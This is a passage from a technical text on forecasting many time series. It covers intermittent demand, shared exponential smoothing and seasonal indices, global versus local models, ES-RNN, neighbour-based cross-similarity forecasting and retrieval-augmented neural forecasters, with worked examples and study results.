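If a series is zero in nine months out of ten, raising the forecast slightly above zero makes it worse in nine months and better in one, so the total absolute error grows. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which is zero whenever more than half the values are zero. Squared error is lowest at the mean, because squaring gives more weight to the one large miss. Like absolute error, MASE is lowest at the median, since it divides the absolute error by the same number for every forecast of a series.

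Teunter and Duncan compared a forecast of zero with five forecasting methods on 5,000 RAF spare parts that averaged one sale a year. The zero forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.58, while the others had between 2.90 and 4.21. It also had the lowest root mean squared error, at 5.86 compared with 6.00 to 6.78 for the others, although squared error should favour a forecast of the mean.

The likely reason is that a method has to estimate the mean, and its estimate fluctuates. In the example above, if sales come at random, the fluctuations of simple smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ add 1 to the squared error of 9, which makes it no better than forecasting zero. For sales of constant size, forecasting zero is more accurate than simple smoothing when the average gap is longer than $2/\alpha$ periods. If the sizes vary, this happens at shorter gaps. Teunter and Duncan used $\alpha = 0.15$, which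 puts the threshold for constant sizes at about 13 months, and the RAF parts had gaps of about a year and very uneven sales.

When most days have no sales, a store that chose its forecasting method by absolute error would forecast zero, hold no stock and miss every sale. In the intermittent series that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, a zero forecast had the lowest MASE but implied persistent stock-outs. The organisers of M5, a 2020 forecasting competition on shop sales, scored point forecasts by a scaled squared error, which favours forecasts of the mean. A store that orders according to the mean at least orders enough over the long run.

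A store cannot decide how much stock to keep from mean demand alone, even if the mean is correct. An item that sells one unit every ten weeks and an item that sells ten units in a single order every hundred weeks both average 0.1 units a week. One unit in stock covers an order for the first item but only a tenth of an order for the second.

Teunter and Duncan therefore judged the methods by the stock levels they led to. For each part, they used four years of data to forecast the mean and standard deviation of demand over the lead time (the wait for a new delivery, nine months on average). From these they set a stock level meant to meet a target service level above 90%, then used the next two years of data to check what share of orders the store would have filled on time. Croston's method, SBA and bootstrapping came clearly closer to the targets than simple smoothing and the moving average.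 Bootstrapping repeatedly draws as many random past months as there are in the lead time and adds up their demand.

Accounting for the sale that starts every lead time improved the results further. Each lead time starts with a sale because a sale triggers the order. If a part sells 10 units in one month out of ten, its average demand over nine months is 9 units. If the first of those months has a sale, the average is 18 units (10 in that month plus 8 over the other eight).

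## Exponential smoothing applied to many series

Forecasters usually apply exponential smoothing to a panel by fitting each series separately. For 1,000 products, they estimate 1,000 values of $\alpha$ and 1,000 sets of seasonal indices, and the data for one product do not inform the estimates for another. This loses little information when histories are long. But two years of monthly sales contain only two Decembers, and fitting the additive Holt-Winters method means estimating seventeen quantities from 24 values. Short histories are common. A quarter of the 48,000 monthly M4 series had 64 values or fewer after the last 18 months of each were held back, according to *Fast ES-RNN* (Redd, Khin and Marini, 2019).

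### Sharing the smoothing parameters

The simplest way to share information across series is to choose one $\alpha$ that minimises their total squared error. The series 10, 12, 11, 15 from the earlier examples has its smallest total squared error near $\alpha = 0.7$. Suppose a second product sold 20, 19, 21, 20, and smoothing starts from a level of 20. Its total squared error is smallest at $\alpha = 0$. With so few values, the difference between 0.7 and 0 may be due to chance.

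Minimising the sum over both products gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.6, which is closer to the first product's value because that product has larger errors. Dividing each product's errors by its mean naive error first, as MASE does, gives a shared value of about 0.45. In a real panel, this scaling keeps the best-selling products from dominating the choice of $\alpha$.

Sharing parameters makes forecasts less accurate when products differ. In Winters's tests, the single set of parameters gave errors 2% to 3% larger than the best individual parameters for the utensil and the paint, and 17% larger for the cellars. The comparison favoured the individual parameters because they were chosen with hindsight.

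### Seasonal indices for a product group

Sharing helps most with seasonal indices, because there are many of them and the method updates each one only once a year. Suppose a shop has one year of sales for three kinds of scarf, with no trend.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of A | 80 | 90 | 70 | 160 | 100 |
| Sales of B | 10 | 20 | 16 | 34 | 20 |
| Sales of C | 11 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 10 |
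| Index of A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Index of B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1 |
| Index of C | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Average of the three indices | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Index of total sales | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1 |

Scarf C's own index gives a forecast of 10 × 1.1 = 11 for the next first quarter, the same as last year's figure. The average index gives a forecast of 8. Forecasters call using the average of the indices Dalhart's method, and using the index of total sales Withycombe's method. The index of total sales depends mostly on scarf A, so Withycombe's method suits a group whose low-selling products have erratic sales.

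A group index has less noise than an individual one, but it is wrong for a product whose season differs from the group's. Let $v$ be the variance of the noise in an index from one year of data, $r$ the number of years and $n$ the number of products, and let $d$ be the difference between the product's true index and the group's. If the noise is independent across products, the mean squared error is $v/r$ for the individual index and $v/(nr) + d^2$ for the group index. The group index is better when

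$$d^2 < \frac{v}{r}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For ten products and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the group index is more accurate than the product's own estimated index after two years if the product's true index is within 0.10 of the group's. After eight years, the difference must be within 0.05. A warm winter that hurts sales of every scarf breaks the assumption that errors are independent across products, and averaging does not remove the shared error.

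*Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting* (Chen and Boylan, 2006) derived rules for choosing between individual and group indices. In simulations, following the rules was more accurate than using any single method throughout. *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*, a later paper by Chen and Boylan, found that the group methods outperformed individual indices. *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices* (Boylan, Chen and colleagues, 2014) studied how to form the groups, since products that a shop puts in the same category do not necessarily share a seasonal pattern.

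Instead of choosing between the individual and group indices, a forecaster can move each individual index part of the way towards the group's. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Moving halfway gives scarf C a first-quarter index of 0.95. *Shrinkage estimators of time series seasonal factors* (2003) recommends simple methods of this kind when histories are short, the data are noisy or there are many series to forecast. In *Generalised estimators for seasonal forecasting by combining grouping and shrinkage approaches*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues worked out how far to shrink towards each type of group index.

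Ouwehand, Hyndman and colleagues, in *A state space model for exponential smoothing with group seasonality*, built group indices into the Holt-Winters method. Each product keeps its own level and trend, but the forecaster updates one shared index with a weighted average over the group:

$$s_t = \gamma \sum_i w_i\,\frac{y_{i,t}}{\ell_{i,t}} + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ are the sales and level of product $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With a single product this is the ordinary seasonal equation.

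### Vector exponential smoothing

In vector exponential smoothing, a forecast error in one series can also change the level of another. The method keeps the error-correction form of simple smoothing but replaces $\alpha$ with a matrix $A$:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_t = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{t-1} + A\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

The vectors $\boldsymbol{\ell}_t$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ hold the levels and forecast errors of all the series. Suppose the first series is ink sales, the second is printer sales, and the rows of $A$ are (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.2). If ink sales exceed their forecast by 10 and printer sales exceed theirs by 20, the level for ink rises by 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 5. The level for printers rises by 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the ink forecast error has no effect on it.

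In vector smoothing, the parameter matrix $A$ has 10,000 entries for 100 products, far too many to estimate from short histories. According to Gardner, Harvey proved in 1986 that forecasters can use ordinary smoothing for each series and choose the parameters from the errors of all the series together. If $A$ has the same $\alpha$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, vector smoothing is the same as simple smoothing of each series with a shared parameter.

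By 2005, Gardner had found only one empirical test, by Pfefferman and Allon. In that test, a vector version of the additive Holt-Winters method was significantly more accurate on two pairs of Israeli tourism series than forecasting each series separately.

### Making products add up to totals

A company may forecast sales of 60 and 30 for two products, but 100 for their total. It could add the product forecasts and plan for 90, but this ignores the history of total sales. It could also split the 100 in proportion to past sales, but this would miss a change in one product's sales.

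Reconciliation adjusts all three forecasts. The least-squares version, which Hyndman and others proposed in 2011, minimizes the sum of the squared adjustments. Here it spreads the gap of 10 evenly, which gives 63.3, 33.3 and a total of 96.7. If some forecasts are more reliable than others, each adjustment can be proportional to that forecast's error variance. With independent errors and variances of 4, 1 and 5, the forecasts become 64, 31 and a total of 95.

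Simple smoothing with one shared $\alpha$ needs no reconciliation. If the products' starting levels add up to the total's starting level, their later levels also add up to the total's, because each update is a weighted sum with the same weights. Fitting $\alpha$ separately for each series breaks this property.

### One model or many

Simple smoothing with a shared $\alpha$ is a global model, since it applies the same function to every series. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) proved that, however different the series are, a global model can in principle produce the same forecasts as any set of local models, which use a separate function for each series.

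Suppose a local method has forecast 1,000 series. A single function can reproduce all 1,000 forecasts by taking each series' history as its input. Two series with identical histories cause no conflict, because the local method gives them the same forecast. In ordinary regression, the same input can require different outputs. For example, a hot day raises ice-cream sales and lowers umbrella sales, so no single function of temperature can predict both.

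The proof shows only that such a function exists, and the function could be a lookup table. The proof also requires the function to use the whole history. If two series both end in 10, 12, 11 but differ before that, a local method can fit a different $\alpha$ to each, while a global function of the last three values must give them the same forecast. Global models may therefore need more lags than the local models they replace.

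Montero-Manso and Hyndman also explain why a global model might forecast better. Suppose the panel has $K$ independent series, each worth $N$ independent observations, and errors on a scale from 0 to 1. If a method chooses among $M$ possibilities, its expected error on new data satisfies

$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{history}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A local method that picks one of three models for each of 100 series has $3^{100}$ combinations to choose from. With $N = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.107. For a global method that chooses among a million functions, it is 0.042. A global method can therefore use many more lags, or a more flexible type of model, before its guarantee becomes as weak as the local one.

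This is a worst-case bound, so a better bound does not guarantee a smaller error. It also applies to the average over the panel, and for a single series the local method has the better bound. The assumption of independent series is doubtful for products that share holidays or economic series that share recessions.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the idea on the 617 monthly series of the M-competition. They divided each series by its naive error and fitted a single linear regression of the next value on the previous 25. With 25 coefficients, this model had a lower MASE than ETS, Theta or automatic ARIMA, which needed about 1,600 parameters for the same series. However, they plotted the test error for every possible number of lags, and a forecaster would have to choose the number without seeing that error. On the monthly M3 data, where the shortest series limited the number of lags, the linear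 model did not come close to the local methods, and only a neural network did.

The hardest test pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly. The global models received only the last 12 values of each series. The table shows the one-step-ahead MASE.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA, fitted to each series | 0.762 |
| ETS, fitted to each series | 0.764 |
| One linear model for all series | 0.928 |
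| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network for all series | 0.815 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network, with frequency and other features as inputs | 0.760 |

The global network was more accurate only when it had information about the frequency, and then only slightly. In separate tests on each frequency, local models fitted the history better than global ones but lost more accuracy on new data, which suggests overfitting. Randomly splitting the monthly M4 series into ten groups and fitting a linear model to each gave better forecasts than a single linear model. Because the groups were random, the gain came from the extra flexibility and not from grouping similar series.

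### Smyl's hybrid of smoothing and a neural network

ES-RNN, which won the M4 competition, is partly local and partly global because it gives each series its own smoothing model but shares one recurrent neural network across all of them (Smyl, 2020, *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*). A recurrent neural network reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next.

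For monthly data, each series has fourteen parameters of its own: a smoothing parameter for the level, another for the season, and twelve starting seasonal indices. Across the 48,000 monthly M4 series, that makes 672,000. The network's weights are the same for every series it trains on. The method works as follows:

1. The program runs the level and seasonal equations of the multiplicative Holt-Winters method, without the trend, through each series.
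2. It takes a window of recent values, covering at least one seasonal cycle, and divides each value by the latest level and by its own seasonal index. It then takes logarithms, which reduce the influence of outliers. With a level of 500 and an index of 1.2, sales of 630 become 630/600 = 1.05, and the logarithm is 0.049.
3. The network receives this window and a code for the type of data, such as finance or industry. It returns one number for each future period, 18 for monthly data.
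4. The program reverses the normalisation. If the network returns 0.03 for a month with an index of 0.9, the forecast is $e^{0.03}$ × 500 × 0.9 = 464.
5. It compares the forecasts with known outcomes and adjusts the network's weights and each series' own parameters together. The levels and indices change as a result, so the program recalculates them in the next round of training.

The network thus supplies the trend, which need not be a straight line. Dividing by the latest level also preserves information about growth, whereas rescaling every series to run from 0 to 1 would make one that grew from 100 to 110 look like one that grew from 100 to 200.

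The training also penalises abrupt changes in the level's growth, so that the seasonal indices capture the seasonal movements and the network mainly models the trend. Smyl thinks the method might not have won without this penalty. The final forecast averages the forecasts of several separately trained versions, so its accuracy did not come from the hybrid structure alone.

Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) argue in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that purely global networks tend to "average their responses too much" across series. Smyl's earlier networks, which received data with the seasonality already removed, beat classical methods on yearly M3 data but not on monthly data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman dispute that networks cannot learn different seasonal patterns, and attribute such failures to too few lags or too simple a network.

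ES-RNN did less well on daily and weekly series. Smyl later found that the smoothing parameters were changing too slowly during training. Tripling their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, brought the accuracy up to that of the best benchmarks. Training was also slow because the original program handled the series one by one. Redd and colleagues processed up to 2,048 series at once on a graphics processor and cut training time for quarterly data by a factor of 322. They left out quarterly and monthly series with fewer than 72 values, although these short series should benefit most from shared information.

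### Learning which model to select

A panel can also help a forecaster choose a model for each series. A program describes each series by numerical features, such as the strength of its trend or the length of its longest flat stretch, and learns which models suit which features. Gardner describes an early example by Meade, who trained such a procedure on simulated series. It consistently picked the best method for new simulated series, but on the 1,001 M-competition series its choices ranked second by mean error and fifth by median error among the methods compared.

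Qi, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to ETS models in *fETSmcs*. They simulated 240,000 series from fifteen models and calculated 59 features for each series. They then trained three classifiers, each made of many decision trees, to predict the error, trend and seasonal components. If the three predictions form an unusable model, the program switches to the most probable usable one.

The classifiers identified the whole model correctly for 63.5% of 48,000 simulated series kept out of training, compared with 55.5% for AICc. This comparison favours the classifiers because the test and training series came from the same simulation. On real data, the gains in mean MASE were small.

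| Data | Selected by AICc | Selected by features |
|---|---|---|
| M4 yearly, 23,000 series | 3.444 | 3.381 |
| M4 quarterly, 24,000 series | 1.161 | 1.160 |
| M4 monthly, 48,000 series | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| Hospital patient counts, 767 series | 0.808 | 0.786 |

On the monthly M4 data, the feature-based forecasts were significantly better for 22.8% of the series and significantly worse for 22.2%. Their prediction intervals were worse on average at all three M4 frequencies. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a few unusual series for which the classifiers selected multiplicative errors, which made the intervals far too wide.

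The clearer advantage is speed, because the program fits one model to each series instead of all the candidates. Forecasting the M4 series took 955 seconds, compared with 5,782 for AICc. Preparing the classifiers took another 10,231 seconds, so the method saves time overall only after three runs of that size.

Barak, Nasiri and Rostamzadeh (2019), in *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach*, instead used real series, the daily cash withdrawals of the NN5 competition. They ranked a wider set of forecasting methods, including ETS and Theta, on these series and trained six types of classifier to predict the best method from a series' features. Forecasts from the chosen methods were generally more accurate than those from any single benchmark method applied to every series, and discarding uninformative features improved accuracy further.

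## Neighbours taken from other series

Neighbours can also come from other series in a panel, which matters most when the series being forecast is short. Suppose a company has 14 years of annual sales and wants forecasts for the next six. With five-year windows, only four past windows have six years of data after them, so a forecast that averages three neighbours uses most of them. If the company instead searches 23,000 other annual series that behave like its own, it can find much closer matches. By the distance formula of Platzer and colleagues, in five dimensions the nearest of four windows is typically 0.76 of the overall spread away, compared with 0.13 for the nearest of 23,000.

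In *Déjà vu*, Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2019) built a method that takes neighbours from other series, after finding that searching within each series gave very poor forecasts on their data. They call the method forecasting with cross-similarity.

### The seven steps

Suppose the target series has $n$ values and the horizon is $h$. From every series in a reference set, the program takes the last $n+h$ values. It uses the first $n$ for matching and the last $h$ as the path that followed, and it skips series that are too short. Each reference series therefore offers one candidate. The method then works as follows:

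1. Remove the seasonal pattern from any series that a statistical test finds to be seasonal.
2. Smooth each series with a local weighted average, which removes noise and outliers.
3. Divide each series by its value at the forecast origin, so that series of different sizes become comparable.
4. Calculate the distance between the target and the first $n$ values of each reference series.
5. Take the $k$ nearest reference series and, for each future period, find the median of their paths.
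6. Multiply the result by the target's own last value.
7. Put the target's latest seasonal pattern back.

The table shows steps 3 to 6 for a target of 40, 44, 50, which becomes 0.80, 0.88, 1 after scaling.

| Reference series | Scaled history | Scaled path |
|---|---|---|
| 160, 172, 200, then 220, 230 | 0.80, 0.86, 1 | 1.10, 1.15 |
| 8, 9, 10, then 10.5, 11 | 0.80, 0.90, 1 | 1.05, 1.10 |
| 240, 270, 300, then 360, 390 | 0.80, 0.90, 1 | 1.20, 1.30 |
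| Median | | 1.10, 1.15 |

The forecasts are 50 × 1.10 = 55 and 50 × 1.15 = 57.5. The mean would give higher forecasts, 55.8 and 59.2, because the third series grew so fast. Kang and colleagues tried the median, the mean and a mean weighted by distance, and found the median slightly better. Because the paths are relative to the last value, the forecasts can go outside the target's historical range, which plain kNN forecasts cannot. The scaling fails if a series contains zeros, and Kang and colleagues do not recommend the method as it stands for intermittent demand.

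### Dynamic time warping

The Euclidean distance compares two series period by period, so two series with the same peak one period apart look very different. Dynamic time warping, which Sakoe and Chiba introduced in 1978 for speech recognition, can stretch or compress time. It can pair a value with an earlier or later value of the other series and use a value more than once, but the pairs must stay in order, and the first values of the two series must be paired with each other, as must the last.

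The program finds the cheapest pairing with a recursion. If $D(v,w)$ is the smallest total difference between the first $v$ values of series $y$ and the first $w$ values of series $q$, then

$$D(v,w) = |y_v - q_w| + \min\{D(v,w-1),\; D(v-1,w-1),\; D(v-1,w)\}$$

The series $y$ = 1, 1, 3, 1 and $q$ = 1, 4, 1, 1 have period-by-period absolute differences of 0, 3, 2 and 0, which total 5. The table shows $D(v,w)$ for each pair of positions.

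| | $q_1=1$ | $q_2=4$ | $q_3=1$ | $q_4=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1=1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $y_2=1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $y_3=3$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| $y_4=1$ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The distance is the bottom right figure, 1. The cheapest pairing matches the two peaks, 3 and 4, and everything else matches exactly.

This flexibility requires more computation. Comparing two series of 108 months period by period takes 108 subtractions, while time warping fills a table of 108 × 108 = 11,664 cells. In the *Déjà vu* tests, time warping took about 6 times as long as the simpler distances for yearly data, 10 times for quarterly data and 27 times for monthly data.

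### What the tests found

Kang and colleagues forecast 3,830 series from the M-competition (M1) and M3: 826 yearly, 959 quarterly and 2,045 monthly. The reference set was the 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series of M4, and they searched for each target's neighbours only among series of the same frequency. The table shows the mean MASE with time warping for different numbers of neighbours.

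| Neighbours | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.345 | 1.440 | 1.080 | 1.659 |
| 10 | 2.846 | 1.297 | 0.950 | 1.446 |
| 100 | 2.777 | 1.254 | 0.936 | 1.413 |
| 500 | 2.783 | 1.250 | 0.932 | 1.411 |
| 1,000 | 2.805 | 1.250 | 0.932 | 1.416 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred neighbours, and anything from 100 to 1,000 works about equally well. Within a single series, forecasters usually average three to seven neighbours, because the next ones are poor matches. But in a reference set of 48,000 monthly series, 500 neighbours are only about the nearest 1%.

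The choice of distance mattered less. With 500 neighbours, the mean MASE was 1.411 for time warping, 1.420 for the sum of absolute differences and 1.421 for the Euclidean distance. The advantage of time warping was statistically significant only for monthly series. Kang and colleagues suggest using time warping only for items that are both important and hard to forecast.

Seasonally adjusting and smoothing the series mattered much more. Without these steps, the MASE with 500 neighbours was 1.504 for quarterly series and 1.153 for monthly ones. With them, using the best of three degrees of smoothing, it fell to 1.246 and 0.922, reductions of 17% and 20%. On yearly series, which have no seasonality to remove, the reduction was 2%. Seasonal adjustment probably accounts for most of the gain, since it lets a target match series with different seasonal patterns.

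Kang and colleagues then compared the method with ETS, ARIMA, Theta and an average of simple, Holt and damped-trend smoothing. They also shortened the histories to 6 to 34 years for yearly series and 3 to 10 years for the others.

- On yearly series, cross-similarity was more accurate than all four at every length, and significantly so when the history was short.
- On quarterly series with more than four years of data, only Theta was more accurate on average.
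- On monthly series, cross-similarity and ETS were about equal and ahead of the rest.

The comparison is biased towards cross-similarity in two ways. Kang and colleagues chose the distance, the number of neighbours and the degree of smoothing by their errors on the same 3,830 series used in the comparison, although the errors barely changed above 100 neighbours, which suggests that this helped only a little. The search for neighbours also ignores dates. M4 came 18 years after M3, so a reference path may cover the same years as a target's test period, or later ones, and leak information from them.

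The method also gives prediction intervals. The program converts the paths of the 500 neighbours to the target's scale and takes their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles in each period as initial bounds. These bounds tend to be too close together because the neighbours resemble each other, so the program lowers the lower bound and raises the upper one by the same percentage, which it chooses by testing on the last $h$ values of the target's history.

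Kang and colleagues scored the intervals by adding their width to a penalty for outcomes outside them, then dividing the sum by the naive error over the history. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the interval. If the interval runs from 90 to 110 and the naive error is 5, the interval scores 20/5 = 4 when the outcome is 108 and (20 + 40 × 5)/5 = 44 when it is 115.

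| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 37.0 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| ARIMA | 45.6 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Theta | 39.6 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| Cross-similarity | 26.4 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of ETS and cross-similarity | 26.8 | 11.2 | 6.6 |

The large gap on yearly series arises mostly because the 95% ETS intervals contained only 81.6% of the outcomes, compared with 88.7% for cross-similarity. Fourteen values are too few to estimate well how wrong a fitted model may be, whereas 500 real paths include some that changed direction. Every method's intervals contained less than 95% of the outcomes at every frequency.

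The average of the ETS and cross-similarity forecasts ranked first for every frequency and length of history, and its point forecasts were significantly better than those of ETS and Theta in every case. On yearly data, however, it was no better than cross-similarity alone. Averaging helps when two methods make different mistakes. If both forecasts have the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging multiplies that variance by $(1+\rho)/2$, which is 0.9 when $\rho = 0.8$. ETS extrapolates the target's own history and cross-similarity copies what happened in other series, so their errors should be less correlated than those of two smoothing methods.

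### Averaging the neighbours' models

A forecaster can also use the model fitted to a neighbouring series instead of that series' values. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Improving Forecasts for Heterogeneous Time Series by "Averaging"*, developed this approach to forecast each week how much food each of a company's smart fridges will need. The data cover 43 fridges, with histories of 2 to 78 weeks.

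The program first fits an ETS model to every series. For each target, it searches for similar series with longer histories, using a form of time warping that can match a short series to part of a longer one. It then runs the model on the target's data with each neighbour's fitted smoothing parameters, and averages the resulting forecasts with the forecast from the target's own model.

For the series 10, 12, 11, 15, the best smoothing parameter is about 0.7, which gives a forecast of 13.8 from a starting level of 10. If the two nearest neighbours have parameters of 0.2 and 0.4, their models forecast 11.4 and 12.5 from the same data, and the average of the three forecasts is 12.6. Averaging moves the forecast towards what is normal for similar series. Unlike one parameter shared by the whole panel, this method adjusts the forecast for an office fridge using only fridges with similar demand.

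Neubauer and Filzmoser also tried giving more weight to closer neighbours, or to models with smaller past errors. They also merged the neighbours into one representative series and fitted a single model to it. For the fridges, their forecasts one week ahead had a mean absolute error of 8.52, compared with 8.66 for ETS, 9.88 for ARIMA and 9.44 for one autoregression fitted to all the fridges together. The mean error was less than 2% lower than that of ETS, but the median error was 12% lower, at 6.92 compared with 7.82.

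The method forecast better than ETS at longer horizons on three of four larger sets of monthly series, which came from M3, hospitals, tourism and a 2016 competition, but it seldom improved forecasts one month ahead. No difference between the methods was statistically significant, but the tests compared average errors on only four or five datasets and were unlikely to detect a small difference. The single autoregression was the best method on the tourism data but failed on the 2016 competition data, with a median absolute error of 219,661 compared with about 100 for the local methods. It has one intercept for all the competition series, which differ enormously in size. Using neighbours avoids this risk because each model starts from the target's own level.

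### Retrieval for neural networks

Neural forecasters usually take a window of fixed length as input, such as the last 96 or 512 values, and ignore earlier values. With retrieval, a program also searches a store of past windows for those that resemble the latest one and passes their continuations to the network as extra input. The network determines how much these continuations affect the forecast, whereas kNN forecasting averages them.

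*Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (Tire, Taga and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea for pretrained forecasting models, which are large networks that forecast a new series without further training. Its method, RAF, averages the most similar past windows together with their continuations and places the result in front of the latest window, as if it were earlier history. RAF improved accuracy across several fields, with greater gains for larger models.

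Programs that take neighbours from other series often compare windows by a learned distance. An encoder network turns each window into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program measures the distance between embeddings. Two windows can then be close even if their values differ period by period.

*TS-RAG* (Ning, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a store of 2.8 million windows from many fields, each kept with the 64 values that followed it. It finds the windows whose embeddings are nearest to that of the latest 512 values, and a small added network weighs their continuations against the internal signal of Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model. Only the added network needs training. On seven standard datasets, the mean squared error fell by 3.5% on average and by up to 6.8%, and the mean absolute error fell by 1.4%.

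In tests of different stores, windows from other fields reduced the squared error, but windows from the same dataset's past consistently gave the lowest errors. Later systems mostly search within the dataset, which often contains many related series, such as readings from several hundred traffic sensors.

One of these is RAEF, which Villa Serna, Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) describe in *Model-Agnostic Retrieval-Augmented Extended Forecasting for Time Series*. It searches 10,000 windows by their raw values, without an encoder, and retrieves sixteen. It places the close matches one after another before the latest window, so that their individual paths stay distinct, and averages only the distant ones. The table shows how much each method reduced the mean MASE of a pretrained model, over six datasets and a horizon of 16 periods. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the dataset.

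| Length of the latest window | RAF | Fine-tuning | RAEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 values | 7.3% | 2.8% | 15.8% |
| 64 values | 1.8% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| 128 values | 0.8% | 2.2% | 11.3% |

With 256 values the gain from RAEF fell to 6%, and with 512 it disappeared. Replacing the raw values with embeddings made RAEF less accurate at every length in the table.

A learned distance can still help if the encoder learns what matters for the forecast. Uhse (2026), in *GNA*, trained an encoder to predict the continuation of each window, so that windows with similar expected futures end up close together. Ranking neighbours by raw values instead raised the squared error by 3.7% on average. The system also selects some neighbours separately for each series. In a network of traffic sensors, the past morning that best matches one road seldom best matches all the others, so half of the ten retrieved continuations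 come from the same past moments for every sensor, and the other half from moments selected using each sensor's own history. Using only one kind raised the error by 5% or 7% on average, depending on which kind was kept.

GNA improved two neural networks in 85 of 96 combinations of dataset and horizon. On four traffic-sensor datasets, it roughly halved one network's squared error. It also learns how much weight to give the neighbours at each horizon. On one of the traffic datasets, the naive forecast received 29% of the weight for the first twelve steps but 3% for steps 49 to 96.

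Retrieval can also correct a model from outside. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, move the model's forecast part of the way towards what its neighbours suggest. If $x$ is the latest value, $T_h$ the weighted average change that followed the neighbours after $h$ periods, and $g$ a number that a small network chooses,

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \hat{y}^{\text{base}}_{T+h} + g\,(x + T_h - \hat{y}^{\text{base}}_{T+h})$$

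With a latest value of 100, an average change of 4, a model forecast of 110 and $g = 0.3$, the corrected forecast is 108.2. The neighbours come from the same series, but the small network was trained on many other series to assess them. ECHO combines this with a second correction learned from the model's own past errors. The two corrections together lowered the squared error in all 45 combinations of five pretrained models and nine datasets, by 9.3% on average. Retrieval accounted for only part of the gain on weather data, where the neighbours alone lowered the error by 3% and the two corrections together lowered it by 8%.

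### When retrieval fails

Retrieval always returns neighbours, even when none is a true match. When Uhse trained and tested GNA with neighbours that belonged to a different query, the squared error was typically 21% higher than with the right ones, whereas removing retrieval raised it by 8%. The network therefore could not fully filter out irrelevant neighbours. On two sets of hourly readings from electricity transformers, GNA made forecasts worse even with the right neighbours. This happened at long horizons, where the level of the retrieved paths had drifted away from that of the target.

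When retrieval helps, it may only be restoring a seasonal pattern that the network's window is too short to show. In *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) gave six neural networks only the last twelve values. The seasonal naive forecast had a lower squared error than the networks on four of seven datasets, by 8% to 44%. Retrieval methods helped most on those four datasets, and their gains shrank as the window grew to cover the cycle. On two datasets with a weak cycle or a dominant trend, no retrieval method reliably helped.

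They also tested the explanation on simulated series. When a smooth cycle repeated regularly, retrieval reduced the error by 7% to 19% in the cases where it should help. When patterns of the same length recurred at random times, the reduction was 0.7% to 2.7%.

Uhse's results suggest that a missing season does not fully explain the gains from retrieval. GNA reduced the error of one network by 12% on electricity data, although the window covered four full days. On the traffic data, where the window covered only a third of a day, GNA also had lower errors than networks designed to learn the daily cycle. But a longer window removed the benefit here too. On one dataset of transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, the gain was 33% with a window of 48 values, 8% with 96 and 1% with 192, and with 336 values retrieval made the forecasts 5% worse. A forecaster with a long window available should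 therefore try that and the seasonal naive forecast before retrieval.

Data leakage can make retrieval look better than it is. If the search covers all of a network's training windows, the nearest neighbour of each is usually the window itself or one shifted by a step, and its continuation is nearly the answer. *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics* (2026) explains that the network then learns to copy instead of learning to forecast. The remedy is to build the store only from training data and to hide windows close to the query. Uhse uses a stricter rule. For a forecast from origin $t$, with a window of $L$ values and a horizon of $H$, a past window that ends at $s$ is eligible only if

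$$s \le t - \max(L, H)$$

so that its continuation is complete by $t$ and it does not overlap the latest window.

Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that the seasonal naive formula, $y_{T+h-m}$, can also leak future data if a program applies it beyond one cycle. With a 24-hour cycle and a 30-hour horizon, it copies the value from six hours after the forecast origin, which nobody has observed yet.

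Pretrained models add another source of leakage, because their training collections may contain the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines a benchmark in which some models had trained on three of the test datasets. On those three, the best pretrained model was 47% to 184% ahead of the best model that had not trained on them. These percentages must be relative to the smaller error, since an error cannot fall by more than 100%. On the other datasets, the lead was 0.3% to 14%. A retrieval store drawn from such a collection can contain the same test data.

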